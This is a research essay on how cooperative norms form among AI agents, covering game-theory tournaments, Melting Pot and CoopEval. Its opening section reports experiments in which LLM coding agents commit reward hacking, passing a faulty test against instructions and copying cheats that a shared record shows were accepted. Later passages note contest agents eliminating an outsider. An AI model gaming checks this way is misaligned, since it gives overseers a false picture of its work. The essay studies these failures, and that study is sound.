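*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that bad conduct can spread even when nobody has trained an agent to promote it. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. The 17 experiments used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could either submit a correct solution that failed or report the problem.

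When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference was largely due to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

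| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so not all models share this behaviour.

Vaid interprets the results as the effect of a norm, because the record showed agents what others did and what the system approved. This fits Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, in which people followed what others had done more than what others thought they should do. But the record also showed agents how to pass a test that honest work could not pass. Approval wasn't necessary for copying, since 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected in all but one of 172 cases. Approval did increase copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent with a line saying that an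 audit had reversed the acceptance. Teammates did not punish honest agents, so the experiments are clearer evidence that forbidden conduct can spread than that a group will enforce it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

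Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. When they did so in the networks, cheating reached only 12 per cent. In smaller teams, the timing of a warning mattered. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't yet show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the system had. Messages in which the cheater endorsed its own method made no difference, whereas the trained agents of Hsing and colleagues depended on argument to spread cooperation. A cheat that works may spread without argument because other agents can see exactly what to copy.

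The tendency to cheat lasted mainly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it hadn't.

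## Which norms would an agent need to cooperate with strangers?

The agents in the previous experiments developed their rules together or could see what the rest of their group was doing. An agent that meets a stranger has no shared past with it, so it doesn't know which rule the stranger follows and can't assume that the stranger learned in the same way. We can identify the norms it would need by asking what goes wrong between two strangers when a norm is missing.

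| Candidate norm | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Do not defect first | Two players who would both return cooperation never begin it |
| Answer breaches in proportion | Weak answers invite exploitation, and excessive ones end cooperation over one mistake |
| Resume cooperation after repair | A single error starts a lasting feud |
| Keep promises | Partners can't rely on messages to plan joint moves |
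| Divide gains acceptably | Partners reject deals that would help them both |
| Learn local conventions | Willing partners fail to coordinate |
| Limit harm to outsiders | Partners gain by taking from somebody else |

An agent has to adopt these rules before it knows whether others share them. Each rule therefore has to work well among agents that share it, without ruining an agent that is the only one following it.

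### First moves and retaliation

The best-known evidence on the first three rules comes from two tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in this report. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the program with the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament in a field of 14. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that it also won the second, whose 62 entrants had been able to study the results of the first.

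Axelrod credited this success to five properties. Tit-for-tat is "nice", which means it never defects first. It retaliates when its partner defects, and it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. It doesn't try to outscore its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand. Tit-for-tat can never finish a match with more points than its partner, because it defects only after the partner has, but it won the tournaments by doing fairly well with almost every partner.

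With these payoffs, the opening move and the size of the retaliation both matter. If two players copy each other's last move but both open with a defection, they defect forever and earn 1 per round instead of 3. A player who never retaliates is easy to exploit, but if both players retaliate permanently, one accidental defection ends their cooperation for good. A tit-for-tat player answers one defection with one defection, which is enough to deter a partner they are likely to meet again.

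Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run might have had a different winner by chance. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with rules like it, and the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves on average.

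Tit-for-tat did less well in a more varied field. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 programs, 209 of which had not been in Axelrod's. Most of the top places went to programs that researchers had optimised by machine learning. These cooperated with one another but seem to have exploited weaker programs. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest place for any program from Axelrod's tournament. A tournament measures how well a program scores against a particular field, and the highest scorer may not be one that would help strangers cooperate.

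### Errors and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat has a weakness that appears when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the second defects by accident.

| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

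Each player keeps defecting in response to the other's last defection, so both alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0 and average 2.5 instead of 3. A second error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each cell of the payoff table. They then average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare the errors are.

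A more generous player cooperates after a defection with probability *g*. In each round of the feud, exactly one player has just suffered a defection, so the feud ends with probability *g* per round. If nobody makes another error, it lasts 1/*g* rounds on average, counting the original mistake.

Against a partner who deliberately defects every round, the forgiving player earns 1 − *g* per round instead of 1, and the defector earns 1 + 4*g*. The table compares this loss with the benefit of forgiving when two forgiving players each make errors in 1 per cent of their moves.

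| Chance of forgiving (*g*) | Average length of a feud | Payoff with a similar player, 1% errors | Payoff against a constant defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | Until the next error | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 10 rounds | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 3 rounds | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 (always cooperates) | 1 round | 2.99 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly nine tenths of the payoff that tit-for-tat loses to errors, and it lowers the payoff against a defector by only a tenth of a point. Forgiving more often adds little and makes defection more attractive.

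We can also calculate how much forgiveness is too much. A partner who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. With a discount factor of *d*, cooperation is at least as good if 3*d*(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, or

*g* ≤ 1 − 2/(3*d*).

If *d* is 0.9, a player can forgive up to about 26 per cent of defections before exploiting that player becomes profitable. The limit is a third when the game is almost certain to continue. At tit-for-tat's own threshold, where *d* is 2/3, any forgiveness makes exploitation profitable.

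When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1 per cent chance of error, the average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent and the rankings changed substantially. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating and mutual defection. It also limits how much it can lose by forgiving, because it checks its partner's record every 25 moves and starts defecting if the partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time. But the winner cooperated in only 61 per cent of its moves, less than the average program, so the noisy tournament didn't simply reward generosity. The programmers also hadn't known that their programs would have to deal with errors.

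The player who defected by mistake can also restore cooperation by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Both players then cooperate again from the third round. A constant defector gains nothing from this rule, but it works only if the players agree on which defection was the offence and which was the punishment, and strangers may not. In Diplomacy, for example, a failed support order can look like a betrayal even when the ally meant to help.

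### Promises, shares and conventions

Strangers who can talk may be able to avoid some of these mistakes, but only if they can believe each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* separates failures of information from failures of commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know all the payoffs, so better understanding alone doesn't help. Suppose one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the dilemma disappears. An unconditional promise to cooperate would fail, because the other player could get 5 by defecting.

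A norm of keeping promises can partly make up for the lack of enforceable commitments. But an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. An agent that always does what it announces may be a reliable ally or an effective extortionist. The norm therefore has to cover which commitments an agent should make as well as whether it keeps them.

Even two honest agents can fail to agree on how to divide a gain. Suppose a joint project would earn 9 and one partner would do two thirds of the work. That partner demands 6 as its fair share, while the other insists on an equal split, 4.5 each. Their demands add up to 10.5, so they make no deal and both get nothing. Both ideas of fairness are defensible, but an agent that accepts only its own can't cooperate with many strangers. If an agent accepts any positive share, though, partners can learn to offer it almost nothing.

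When agents lack a shared standard, agreeing on a procedure can help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of "cut and choose", in which one player divides a resource and the other picks a part. If the first player divides it into two parts that they value equally, each player gets at least half by their own valuation, and neither needs to know what the other values. But both must accept the procedure, and the resource must be easy to divide.

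Conventions differ from the other norms because an agent can't know in advance which ones a new group uses. Good cooperators can do badly together if they have learned incompatible conventions, as the two separately trained versions of DORA showed. An agent can, however, bring a habit of watching how the group's members coordinate and adapting to them.

Partners can follow all these rules and still harm others. Students who share answers during an exam may keep their promises, divide the work fairly and forgive each other's mistakes. Agents therefore need a separate norm that protects people outside the arrangement. No alliance can fully satisfy this norm in standard Diplomacy, because the game is zero-sum.

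### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers have tested some of these abilities by placing trained agents among partners they haven't met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main set of tests. Agents first train with each other in a game. The researchers then stop the training and add "background" players, trained separately to behave in particular ways. In Cleanup, for example, one background player cleans the river only if others are cleaning.

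The tests in the Melting Pot suite take three forms. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the others' conventions. In universalization mode, copies of a single agent fill every position, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. The original suite had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it, and most of the scenarios are mixed-motive.

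Agents that cooperated in training often did not benefit from cooperating with new partners. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, rewarding each agent either for its own results or for the group's average result. In Stag Hunt, the group-rewarded versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the self-interested versions, but with new partners they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The same thing happened in a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

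Other games gave different results. In Cleanup, only agents trained on group rewards learned to do significantly better than random play. Background players also generally earned more with partners trained this way. Self-interested training therefore doesn't solve the problem either. Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents would need to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation.

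In 2023, researchers ran a public contest using four Melting Pot games. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios they hadn't seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents. But the ranking counted only what a team's own agents earned, and the highest-scoring teams often left the background players badly off.

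The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game, including a way to tell its own agents from outsiders. In a recorded game by one of the leading teams, two agents eliminated the only outsider and then shared the territory. The two coordinated well and stayed at peace with each other, but a measure of cooperation that ignored the outsider would have missed the harm to it.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest, using a statistical model to infer agents' abilities from the kinds of scenario in which they did well. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial abilities, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. The contest therefore provides only weak evidence that agents had become better at cooperating with strangers.

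The next contest, held in 2024, used language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings in which agents talked and acted in ordinary language. For example, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The 25 teams wrote the code that handled an agent's memory and reasoning, but all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, some of which included agents from other leading teams.

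The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour.

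Several participants reported much better results in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so some teams probably fitted their agents too closely to the practice partners. The small model was also a limitation because it sometimes produced irrelevant text. The results show that a cooperative design can fail with new partners, but they are little evidence of how well a stronger model would do.

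### When rules change the incentives

In CoopEval, the comparison of mechanisms described earlier, Tewolde and colleagues used stronger models and simpler games, and told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows scores averaged over four social dilemmas, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
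|---|---|---|
| No added mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with their own past visible | 0.321 | Not measured |
| New partners, with their former partners' past also visible | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Under mediation, players can let a program choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. For example, the program might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on them. One good proposal was often enough for everybody to cooperate. The published margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain.

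In the two reputation variants, players changed partners but still met for many rounds and could see how a new partner had behaved. The score fell from 0.587 to 0.321 with the shorter record, and was lower still when the record went further back through former partners. In principle, the longer record should help players tell whether an earlier defection was an offence or a response to one, but the models didn't seem to use it that way. They often expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions, and they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

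Some models also broke the first candidate norm. When partners changed, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in two of the games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often opened those games with defection even when they would keep the same partner.

These failures occur even though cooperative equilibria exist. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can make an outcome an equilibrium if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game. For reputation, the proof uses the longer record, and both repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. But defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the theorem doesn't show how strangers would find the better equilibrium.

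The last column of the table comes from a simulation of selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common. With no mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that had sometimes cooperated. Selection led to almost full cooperation when the games included repetition, mediation or contracts. The models did not learn during the simulation and only their shares of the population changed, so the result doesn't show that further training under the same rules would have the same effect.

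Contracts also divided the gains unequally, so an enforced agreement can make both players cooperate and still give the better negotiator more. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450.

### Norms in the agent or rules around it?

One response to these results is to build better norms into agents. The strongest argument for this is that an agent can follow its norms even where nobody enforces rules. Diplomacy has no mechanism for enforcing agreements between players, and most contracts don't cover every situation that might arise. Norms can also restrain an agent when enforcement would not, for example when both parties to a deal would gain by harming an outsider.

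The main objection is that one designer doesn't control the other agents. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that an open system can't assume that every participant has received the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to give up some payoff will survive stronger optimisation. GPT-4o's disappearance from the simulated population and the exploitation of group-rewarded agents in Melting Pot both support this. The objection is much weaker against reciprocal norms, which limit what a defector can gain, but these norms work only when agents meet repeatedly or have a usable record of past behaviour.

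The alternative is to use enforceable rules that make cooperation in each agent's interest. The strongest argument for this approach is that the designer of a marketplace or other platform can do this without knowing or changing what the agents want. In CoopEval, self-interested models cooperated far more with contracts than without them, and selection strengthened cooperation.

The main objection to relying on rules is that somebody has to observe what the agents do, collect the payments and decide whom the rules should protect. CoopEval's program could monitor every action and enforce every contract perfectly. Its results also apply only to the particular designs it tested, and Tewolde suggests that reputation may have done badly because the agents had no shared norm for interpreting one another's records. In that case, the rules would still depend on the agents' own norms.

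Enforcement seems better for promises between strangers when a platform can check the relevant actions. It removes much of the temptation to cheat, and an honest agent doesn't have to guess whether its partner is honest too. Agents still need their own norms for forgiving mistakes, learning conventions and dealing with situations that no contract covers. Both approaches can harm outsiders. A platform that reliably enforces agreements will also enforce a price-fixing deal unless its rules forbid it, and agents with a strong norm of keeping promises will honour the same deal without enforcement.
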